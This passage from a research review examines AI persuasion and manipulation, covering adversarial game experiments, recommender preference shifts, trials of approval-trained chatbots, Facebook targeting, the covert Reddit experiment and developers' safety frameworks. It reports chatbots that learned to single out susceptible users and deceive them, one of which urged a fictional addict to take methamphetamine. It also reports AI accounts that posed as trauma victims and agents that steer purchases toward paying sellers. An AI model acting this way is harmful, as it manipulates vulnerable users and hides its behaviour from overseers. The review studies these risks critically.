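In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. When the researchers trained it to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than random play did. When they trained it for fairness instead, the two players' earnings were closer together.

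The adversary's success depended on a good model of how people learn. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. It got the formula to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model imitating human players to do so only 58% of the time. So this kind of steering requires predicting players' reactions, but not their traits.

It is less clear how much the adversary gained from watching individuals. In the attention game, it received no information about the person and used an order of symbols that caused mistakes in people generally. In the other two games, it followed each person's moves, but the researchers didn't test it without that information.

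### A competition to bias choices

A competition based on the game with two squares provides a rough comparison. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to bias people's choices using either psychological principles or mathematical models of choice. Some entries fixed the position of every reward in advance, while others could respond to the player. The organisers recruited 3,521 people, and each played against one entry.

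*Beyond intuition*, a Hebrew University news release about the work of Yonatan Loewenstein, Ohad Dan and Ori Plonsky, reports that mathematical models can influence people more effectively than intuition. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own entry, built on an intuition, beat all the others. Both findings can be right because the models won among the schedules fixed in advance, while the entry by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues responded to the player.

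The algorithm was based on the intuition that people like patterns. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth, which gave players a rule to discover and confirm. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player returned to the target. The algorithm placed the other option's rewards where a player committed to the target would miss them, or saved them for the final rounds.

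Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with about 65% for the best fixed schedule. If they would otherwise have split their choices evenly, a schedule that was identical for everyone achieved about three-quarters of the total shift. Responding to the player may have added the other five points or so, although the winning entry also used a different idea, which could account for some of them. Its result was about the same as that of Dezfouli's adversary, which had needed data from 484 earlier players. (The two never competed directly.)

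How people ordinarily play may show which of them are easier to steer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to behaviour in the reward and attention games. In the reward game, the adversary changed how players responded to finding nothing but not how they responded to a reward. A player's ordinary behaviour predicted how much the adversary would disrupt it, with a correlation of −0.60. That accounts for 36% of the variation, far more than language models could explain about most people's personalities. But part of the correlation would be an artefact if the researchers measured disruption as the change from that same ordinary behaviour, because a player whose starting measurement is unusual by chance will tend to look more changed afterwards.

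### Recommenders that change what people like

Social networks and video sites use recommender systems to decide what to show each user. A recommender that maximises the next click has to match what the user likes now. One that maximises engagement over a longer period can also change the user's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be offered. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained to look ahead scored 7.49 on total engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. It also shifted users' tastes much further and made them more alike.

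The researchers then scored the same recommendations by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the far-sighted one −0.08. The far-sighted system did better on the measure a company would normally use, but it recommended things its users would originally have found worthless.

Whether those users were worse off depends on which of their tastes should count. People's tastes also change without manipulation, so preserving the original ones isn't an attractive goal. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the change that random recommendations would have produced as a rough benchmark. Penalising the far-sighted system for departing from users' original tastes and from that benchmark reduced its engagement score by about 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

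The simulation shows that a recommender can find this strategy, but it doesn't show that real recommenders use it. Carroll and colleagues designed the setting so that changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender, and they caution that real users are more complicated.

Field trials have since tested how ranking affects real people, with mixed results. For "How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?" (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months in 2020. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In "Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization" (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found that X users who saw fewer hostile political posts for ten days became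 about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale. Neither trial compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to look ahead.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same incentive in chatbots. They trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up in a chat app, from users simulated by another language model. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who rewarded such behavior. In one conversation, a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict that he needed methamphetamine to get through his working week.

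Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the same share as in the earlier betting site example, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Some arithmetic shows why training can produce this. Suppose that praising a bad plan raises approval from 50% to 90% among the susceptible 2% but lowers it to 30% among other users. A chatbot that praises everyone's bad plans loses about 19 points of approval on average. One that praises only susceptible users' bad plans gains 0.8 points. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the training signal penalizes this behavior.

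Such behaviour is easy to miss. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The behaviour also makes it harder to distinguish steering with a profile from steering without one. Nobody gave these models a profile or asked them to infer traits, but they learned to infer the one trait that affected their reward.

Simulated users may reward flattery or deceit more readily than people do, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in practice. A milder problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The incident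 is evidence that training on approval can make a deployed chatbot worse, but not that the chatbot singled out vulnerable people.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which flattering AI advice made people less inclined to be considerate in a conflict. In other experiments it cites, repeated exposure left people less satisfied with their human relationships.

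### What changed over five days

In a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, or one that received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in.

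In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. Neither kind of tailoring made a detectable difference to these trends. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than tailoring. This is plausible, but the trial tested exposure much less rigorously than tailoring, because everyone had five sessions and there was no group with less exposure for comparison. People may have given higher ratings partly because they had learned how to use the chatbot, or because they preferred the later topics.

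Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. Participants in every group described their conversations as increasingly intimate, with no difference between groups. But the number of personal disclosures the researchers counted in the messages rose by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 without it. Over the whole trial, people made an average of 3.34 disclosures per conversation with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the pattern is real, a chatbot that remembers people collects more information about them without seeming more intrusive.

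On the first day, people were less receptive to advice from either tailored chatbot than to advice from the untailored one. The researchers suggest that people disliked a chatbot that seemed to know them too soon, but the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember that day. Its instructions on how to tailor answers are a likelier cause in that group, and perhaps in the other tailored group too. Receptiveness then rose in all three groups, most steeply among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary.

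After the last session, participants did a task in which they could accept the AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted about half a suggestion more than the untailored group when the suggestions were plausible, but no more when they were impossible. This looks more like slightly greater trust than blind reliance, but the analysis was exploratory and the result might not hold up.

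After five days, people whose chatbot had no memory, or only memory of earlier conversations, had become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such decline. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for a friend.

None of these chatbots was meant to steer anyone towards a particular choice. Closeness, disclosure and openness to advice could all help a persuader, but the trial didn't test whether they do.

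### What a month added

The month-long trial by the UK AI Security Institute is stronger evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change people over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user over 20 daily sessions. They did this by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. ("Steering" here refers to the model, not the person.) Multiplying the pattern by a larger number makes the model seek a relationship more strongly, and a negative number makes it avoid one.

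Kirk and colleagues assigned this intensity at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the chatbot's behaviour, which is not possible for the rising ratings in the five-day trial. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the chatbot could use their earlier chats. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, relationship-seeking affected some measures of attachment. Access to earlier chats did not change people's social and emotional health or how appealing they found the chatbot, but led them to see it more as a friend than as a tool.

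This supports Anna Gausen's argument that influence can build up with exposure, as does the earlier finding that people wanted more companionship from the AI while enjoying it less. But the researchers chose the chatbot's behaviour themselves, and the model didn't learn from anyone's reactions. Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, and Kirk and colleagues showed that a chatbot behaving in a particular way for weeks can affect people. Neither study tested whether a chatbot trained on real users' reactions would gain more influence over them over several weeks.

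### Adapting to a pulse

Wearable devices can measure some reactions that people don't put into words. *Sensed but Not Told* reports an experiment in which 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets and each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

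Before people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. After the researchers told them, the gap shrank to 0.33 points. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without, and this difference showed no corresponding drop after the disclosure. The disclosure always came halfway through, after two conversations, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of those conversations.

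These differences are large for a trial of tailoring, but the signals may not have caused them. The chatbot without the signals also lacked the instructions to infer a person's state and adapt to it. On average, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. A more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's pulse. Another condition could have tested this by giving the chatbot the same instructions but readings from a different person, much as Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages tailored to the wrong attributes. The experiment included only 24 people, who discussed different topics in each condition, so it justifies running that comparison but doesn't reliably estimate the effect.

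### From games to real decisions

In an account of Dezfouli's work for CSIRO, Donnellan (2021) describes the games as "limited and unrealistic situations". The adversary controlled everything players could learn about the two squares, whereas the nurse can compare meal-kit prices, ask a colleague or delete the app. Players also had little reason to resist, because being steered cost them about three cents. In the competition, people who divided their choices fairly evenly against the winning algorithm found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6.

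The games also produced feedback unusually quickly. If the nurse orders one meal kit a week, a seller will need almost two years to observe 100 choices, while a video app can observe that many in an evening. The laboratory results are therefore most relevant to small, frequent choices, such as whether to watch another video or open a notification, on platforms that control what people see.

Practising on simulated people would be difficult for more complicated decisions. Even when the choice was between two squares, the adversary did better against simulated people (76%) than against real ones (70%). To practise steering someone's spending, a system would need something like a digital twin. The twins described earlier were poor at predicting individuals' choices in economic games and were often more rational than the people they represented, so the system might learn to exploit weaknesses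 that only the twins have. A large platform can avoid this problem by learning directly from its users, which few academic researchers can do.

For conversation, the best evidence so far comes from a reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on how people's views had changed. It produced modest gains in persuasion, which were especially small for leading commercial models, and its training data covered only single conversations.

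Researchers could test whether learning from reactions gives an AI more power over real decisions by recruiting several thousand people to buy groceries through an AI assistant for six months, with their own money. For each person, they would randomly pick target products similar in price and quality to the alternatives, so that steering people toward them would do little harm. The first group would get an assistant with no target, and the second would get a strong persuader that never changed. The third group's persuader would keep training on everyone's reactions without tracking individuals. The fourth group would get that same persuader with a record of their own reactions, and the fifth would get it with a stranger's record.

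The most informative result would be how the share of target purchases changed from month to month. If the persuaders that kept learning steadily increased their lead over the fixed one, single-session trials would be underestimating this kind of influence. If their lead stopped growing after a few weeks, the concern about slow accumulation would be weaker. If persuaders did better with people's own records than with strangers' records, that would show that learning about the individual mattered. With one purchase per person, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 people per group, and repeated purchases would reduce that number.

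Researchers should keep recording purchases for a month after the persuasion stops, then reveal the targets and ask people which purchases they would make again. Participants would have to agree beforehand to use an assistant that might try to influence them. Knowing this could make them warier than ordinary customers, so the trial might underestimate how much a company could influence its customers.

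## Whether the effects hold outside experiments

Participants in an experiment agree to read a message or finish a conversation, usually for money, but people scrolling through Facebook haven't agreed to do either. Evidence from settings like Facebook is scarcer, and much of it comes from platforms that decide for themselves who sees which message.

### Personality ads on Facebook

The best-known field test of tailoring is the 2017 study by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues, "Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion". Its three Facebook ad campaigns reached about 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find pages whose fans tended to score high or low on a trait, and showed ads to those fans.

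One campaign advertised a beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, with one ad written for extraverts and another for introverts. Women who saw the ad that matched the personality inferred from their Likes were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something. But only 390 women bought anything. If matched and mismatched ads reached equal numbers, matching added about five purchases per 100,000 women. In a second campaign, for a crossword app, matching ads to people's openness increased installations by about 30%.

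Only the third campaign had anything like a generic message. People whose Likes suggested introversion saw either a puzzle game's usual ad, which promised intense action, or a new one about winding down after a hard day. The new ad produced about 20% more installations. But no extraverts saw either ad, so the new ad may have been better for everyone.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in "Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity" (2018). When an advertiser runs two ads on Facebook, the platform predicts who will respond to each one, shows it to those people and updates its predictions as results arrive, so the two audiences aren't random halves of the same group. Suppose the extraverts' ad gets its first clicks from women who shop online a lot. Facebook will then show the ad to more women like them, and sales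 will rise even if matching the ad to their personalities didn't make it more convincing.

Matz and her colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had a point, because the better ad depended on the audience. If one ad had simply attracted keener shoppers, it should have won with both introverts and extraverts. But Facebook may also be better at finding buyers when an ad suits the audience, which would produce the same pattern. The campaigns are decent evidence that matching Facebook ads to audiences can increase sales, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the wording and how much from Facebook's choice of who saw the ads.

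### What Cambridge Analytica had

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made personality targeting notorious in 2018. It got its data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist. About 270,000 people had installed his quiz app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan used Likes to estimate the personalities of about 30 million Americans and passed the scores to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's.

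The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized Cambridge Analytica's servers and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It concluded that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff had doubted the predictions. The company's claim to hold over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans looked exaggerated.

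The effect on the 2016 election is unknown, because the regulator examined files and emails rather than voters, and nobody ran a trial. It was probably small, though that doesn't excuse taking the data without permission. Inferring personality from Likes and then choosing an ad by personality relies on two weak correlations, and in experiments by Coppock and colleagues, ordinary campaign ads that year moved voting intentions by less than a percentage point.

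### AI-written ads on Meta

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested AI tailoring on Meta's platforms. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B wrote ads for articles in *The Guardian*, and the researchers chose the best ads for one article. British users saw a picture with no text, a generic ad or one of three tailored ads. One tailored ad changed the tone, another added themes associated with the audience, and the third stressed the parts of the article likely to interest that audience. The table gives the percentage of people reached by each ad who liked, shared, saved or otherwise engaged with it.

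| Audience | No text | Generic | Tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of tailoring had a significant overall effect, and changing the tone reduced engagement among older people. But this is a weak test of tailoring. Each version reached only about 480 to 820 people, so the test could easily miss a gain of two or three percentage points. Pooled engagement was 22.0% for the tailored ads and 20.6% for the generic ones. The picture without any text also got 20.6%. If the words made so little difference, tailoring them could do little to raise engagement. The tailoring also used only age or gender, which is far less than Meta knows about its users.

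The experiment was also not fully randomised. Meta's testing tool gives each ad a separate audience, but within that audience Meta still shows the ad to the people it expects to engage. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this. In a second experiment, they removed all targeting instructions and let Meta decide who saw each ad. Men made up 62.7% of the audience for the picture alone, but 54.4% when the ad had text in a tone meant for women. Changing the text therefore changed who saw the ad, which is the problem Eckles and his colleagues had described.

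Tailoring a message could also backfire, because the platform makes its own prediction of what people want and may not show the message to its intended readers. People aged 55 and over made up 14% of the audience for the picture but only 8% of the audience for an ad written in a tone meant for them.

Much stronger evidence that personal data helps advertisers comes from an experiment inside Meta's ad system. In "Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta" (2022), Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues studied more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta randomly either used or ignored people's activity on other websites and apps when choosing who would see an ad. Without that data, the typical cost of winning one additional customer rose by roughly a third. The gain from using the data came from choosing the audience, since the ads stayed the same. It is worth a large sum across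 the industry, but it is far from control over any one customer.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The most direct comparison of tailored and generic AI arguments outside a laboratory was one that its participants didn't know about. Researchers at the University of Zurich, who have not made their names public, used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, describes three randomly assigned approaches:

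- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Tailored.** They also got the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- **Community style.** A version of GPT-4o, trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past, wrote in the manner of the forum.

For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and an AI judge picked the winner in a knockout tournament. Tailored comments earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8% and community-style ones 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for ordinary users' direct replies.

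The tailoring gain was therefore 1.2 percentage points. The analysis included only 478 posts, or about 160 for each approach if they were evenly divided, so the true figure could be from about 7 points worse to 10 points better. The experiment found no clear benefit from tailoring but was too small to rule out a considerable one. The generic models had the post author's own explanation of the view they were arguing against, which may help more with persuasion than a guess at the author's age.

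The 2.7% rate for humans includes hurried replies from passers-by, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts, so the comparison may favor the AI. The generic AI still ranked above about 96% of experienced users with many earlier deltas. But the researchers had to drop more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts were later deleted. A delta is also a public courtesy, which makes it an imperfect measure of a changed mind. People who post on this forum have asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI already had their attention.

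Some of the comments depended on lies. Linch (2026) recounts in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to the summary, a researcher had reviewed every comment before posting to exclude harmful or unethical content. The results may be due as much to invented experience as to argument.

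The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the full study. Other researchers therefore can't check the analysis or find out whether lying helped.

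### Why laboratory persuasion may not travel

By late 2026, AI had beaten expert debaters and fundraisers in controlled trials, but several writers saw little sign of such persuasive power outside them. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined. Linch bases this estimate more on an overall impression of the real world than on the experiments, but acknowledges that experiments may not show everything the models can do.

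*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a few campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. In one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three in every thousand targeted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the texts as a way to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the low figure isn't entirely a failure of persuasion.

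Tadepalli also notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because the ads had none of the back-and-forth that made chatbots persuasive in trials, and because a four-point polling error would have hidden a one-point effect on the vote.

Getting people to talk to a chatbot also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much by combining experiments on 10,417 people with a small advertising campaign. In one experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then paid Meta $199.74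 to invite people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, one persuaded voter costs $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, lowered this to $48.

Chen and colleagues estimate that video ads cost $100 per persuaded voter, more than the chatbot, but they discounted only the ads' effect for use outside a survey. They asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the estimate uses the lowest, 1%, and leaves the chatbot's effect at 100%. With the median answer, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, its cost would exceed $300. Chen and colleagues are open about the assumption, and nobody knows which method is cheaper in practice.

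Their argument about scale is stronger. Of 8,253 people who saw an ad offering $1 for a chat, only 73, fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages. According to Simon, conversations in the large British study were 41–52% more persuasive than a single written message. A written message that reached twice as many people as the conversations did would therefore have a larger total effect.

Distrust is another obstacle to persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. The "Sponsored" labels in the book trial had no such clear effect, so warnings may work better for political opinions than for shopping. Outside experiments, voters often know who is behind a campaign's messages, and most already have a side.

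Campaigns also face opponents. A trial usually presents one side of an issue, while voters in an election hear both sides and are also influenced by news, friends and party loyalty. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had an average effect of about zero on general-election votes. Some early contact did persuade people, but the effect had faded by election day. Fading matters less to a shop, because a customer who later changes her mind has already paid.

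### Influence that nobody sees

One reply is that successful covert influence leaves few traces. Tadepalli sees plenty of bot accounts on Twitter and no sign that they persuade anyone, but the accounts people recognise as bots are probably the clumsy ones. The Zurich researchers say they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView for four months without anyone raising the suspicion that AI wrote them. OpenAI's reports on foreign influence operations are similarly limited to operations the company has caught. None of the five in its first report, from 2024, got past the second level of a six-level scale of how far such operations spread.

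This reply is weak on its own, because we would also see no traces if there were no influence. A better argument is that the company behind a popular chatbot already has people's attention. According to the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*, conversations with AI can also shift people's views even when the system isn't trying to persuade them.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. The first was unmodified. The second secretly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The third was unmodified until the end, when it held a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the secret persuasion shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted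 it by 21 points.

That is the best evidence so far against the fear that assistants will quietly change people's politics. With around 1,000 people in each group, a 1-point shift is hard to distinguish from none. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an argument.

The result depends on how often the policy came up, though. People ask chatbots about recipes and spreadsheets much more than about taxes, and this chatbot discussed the policy only when the conversation led there. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might annoy people or reveal that it was trying to influence them. A 1-point effect, if real, would be about as large as that of a campaign ad, and a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users would pay nothing to reach them.

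The effects are harder for sceptics to dismiss in shopping, because someone who asks an assistant what to buy wants a recommendation. The book trial was an experiment, but people also ask for help choosing products in everyday life.

### Who has both the data and the motive

OpenAI already uses people's chats to choose ads in ChatGPT. In January 2026, before testing began, the company promised not to show ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. The sponsored chatbots it announced in September are a different kind of ad, because a business pays for the conversation itself.

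Meta can connect chats to an older and larger advertising system. It announced in "Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta" (2025) that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might get ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health or ethnic origin for ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Facebook and Instagram also record what people do after they see an ad. David Rand considered this kind of feedback the main advantage of commercial targeting over political targeting.

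Amazon sells most of the products that its shopping assistant, Rufus, recommends. In October 2025 the company told investors that customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. People who ask detailed questions about a kettle were probably closer to buying one anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how much Rufus persuades them. Amazon would need to withhold Rufus from a random group of customers to find out how much it changes what they buy.

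The following month, Amazon said that Rufus could buy a product automatically once its price fell to a level the customer had set. Agents that buy on a person's behalf can steer a purchase without persuading anyone. Suppose the nurse tells an agent to order dinners for under $80 a week. Three meal kits fit the budget, and the maker of one pays a commission to the company that owns the agent. The agent orders that one, she likes it well enough, and she never sees the other two. An attitude survey would show no influence, because her opinion of meal kits hasn't changed.

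The agent's owner needs to predict only which substitutes the customer would accept without complaint, not which argument would persuade her. Her past orders and refunds would be a good guide. Outside sellers can also try to influence the agent instead of the customer. In "What Is Your AI Agent Buying?" (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues found that shopping agents' choices depended on where a product appeared on the page, and that small changes to its description could noticeably increase its sales.

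No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Meta or Amazon uses an agent this way. But most of the field research concerns politics, a subject OpenAI and Meta say they keep separate from their chat-based ads. Much less public research covers purchases, where these companies have detailed data and a reason to use it.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Getting the missing evidence mostly requires access, since the companies already have the users, the records and the means to assign people at random. A company could model a test of chat histories on Meta's experiment with data from other websites. It would randomly divide users into four groups. It would choose ads for the first using all its data, for the second using only the current conversation, and for the third using no personal information. The fourth would see no ads, to show how many people would have bought anyway.

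To test whether tailored wording works, the company should first decide who will see an ad, then pick the tailored or the generic version at random, so that the platform's optimisation can't influence who gets which version. It should also report results for everyone it assigned, including people who never noticed the ad. If 1% of people order after a generic ad, about 160,000 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 1.1%. Most universities couldn't run a test that large, but it would be small for a platform with a billion users.

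To study agents that buy things for people, researchers would need the options the agent considered, any payments attached to them and the agent's instructions. Randomly switching a commission between equally suitable products would show whether money changes what the agent buys. Returns, cancellations and later complaints would help distinguish good recommendations from merely profitable ones, but only imperfectly, because customers can't complain about options they never saw.

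Outside researchers should register the analysis in advance and be free to publish any result. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies are a partial precedent, since Meta ran the experiments and academics controlled the published analysis. If tailoring to full chat histories worked only slightly better in such trials than tailoring to the current conversation alone, that would support the sceptics where their case is now weakest. A gain that grew with the length of the history would support Matz and Salvi, though the companies might prefer not to publish it.

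## How AI developers test for manipulation and where they set limits

AI developers publish frameworks describing which abilities would make them add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Google DeepMind's framework includes manipulation, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks. Neither Google DeepMind's criteria for manipulation nor OpenAI's old criteria for persuasion mention personal data or how well a model predicts people.

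### What the developers have committed to

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI. The level depends on a model's effect on people rather than its ability to predict them, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same speech could reach it.

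Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. The company gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe". If a model reached the level, the company would add safeguards such as monitoring and further training, and an internal body would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That body can consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, so a manipulative model might be easier to release if rival models are also manipulative. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this reliance on internal judgement.

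The framework also has lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though none of them cover manipulation. It treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", so it isn't clear that its manipulation level would apply if Google's own products steered people for Google's benefit.

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would have reached the "high" level if its content was as persuasive as that of a top political campaign, and the "critical" level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of risk and no longer includes persuasion.

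OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company also said that its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that it has safeguards to enforce this. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the company's explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the framework's first version and strongly objected to its removal.

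OpenAI's criteria have some merit. In the contests with debaters, most of AI's effect on political attitudes had faded within ten months, so it was hardly irreversible. But taking out a loan or abandoning medical treatment can be irreversible, and a ban on political manipulation covers neither.

The 2025 Model Spec forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views, but allows persuasive political content for a general audience. Personal data added little to persuasion in the *Science* study, so the rule restricts tailoring, the part of AI persuasion that seems to matter least in politics.

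Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered persuasion too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with outside review. Because the policy addresses catastrophic risks, it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that persuades people to buy things they don't need.

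### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind bases its tests for the manipulation level on the study by Akbulut and colleagues. The study consists of nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read slanted information cards, while the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. In the other, it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

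The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

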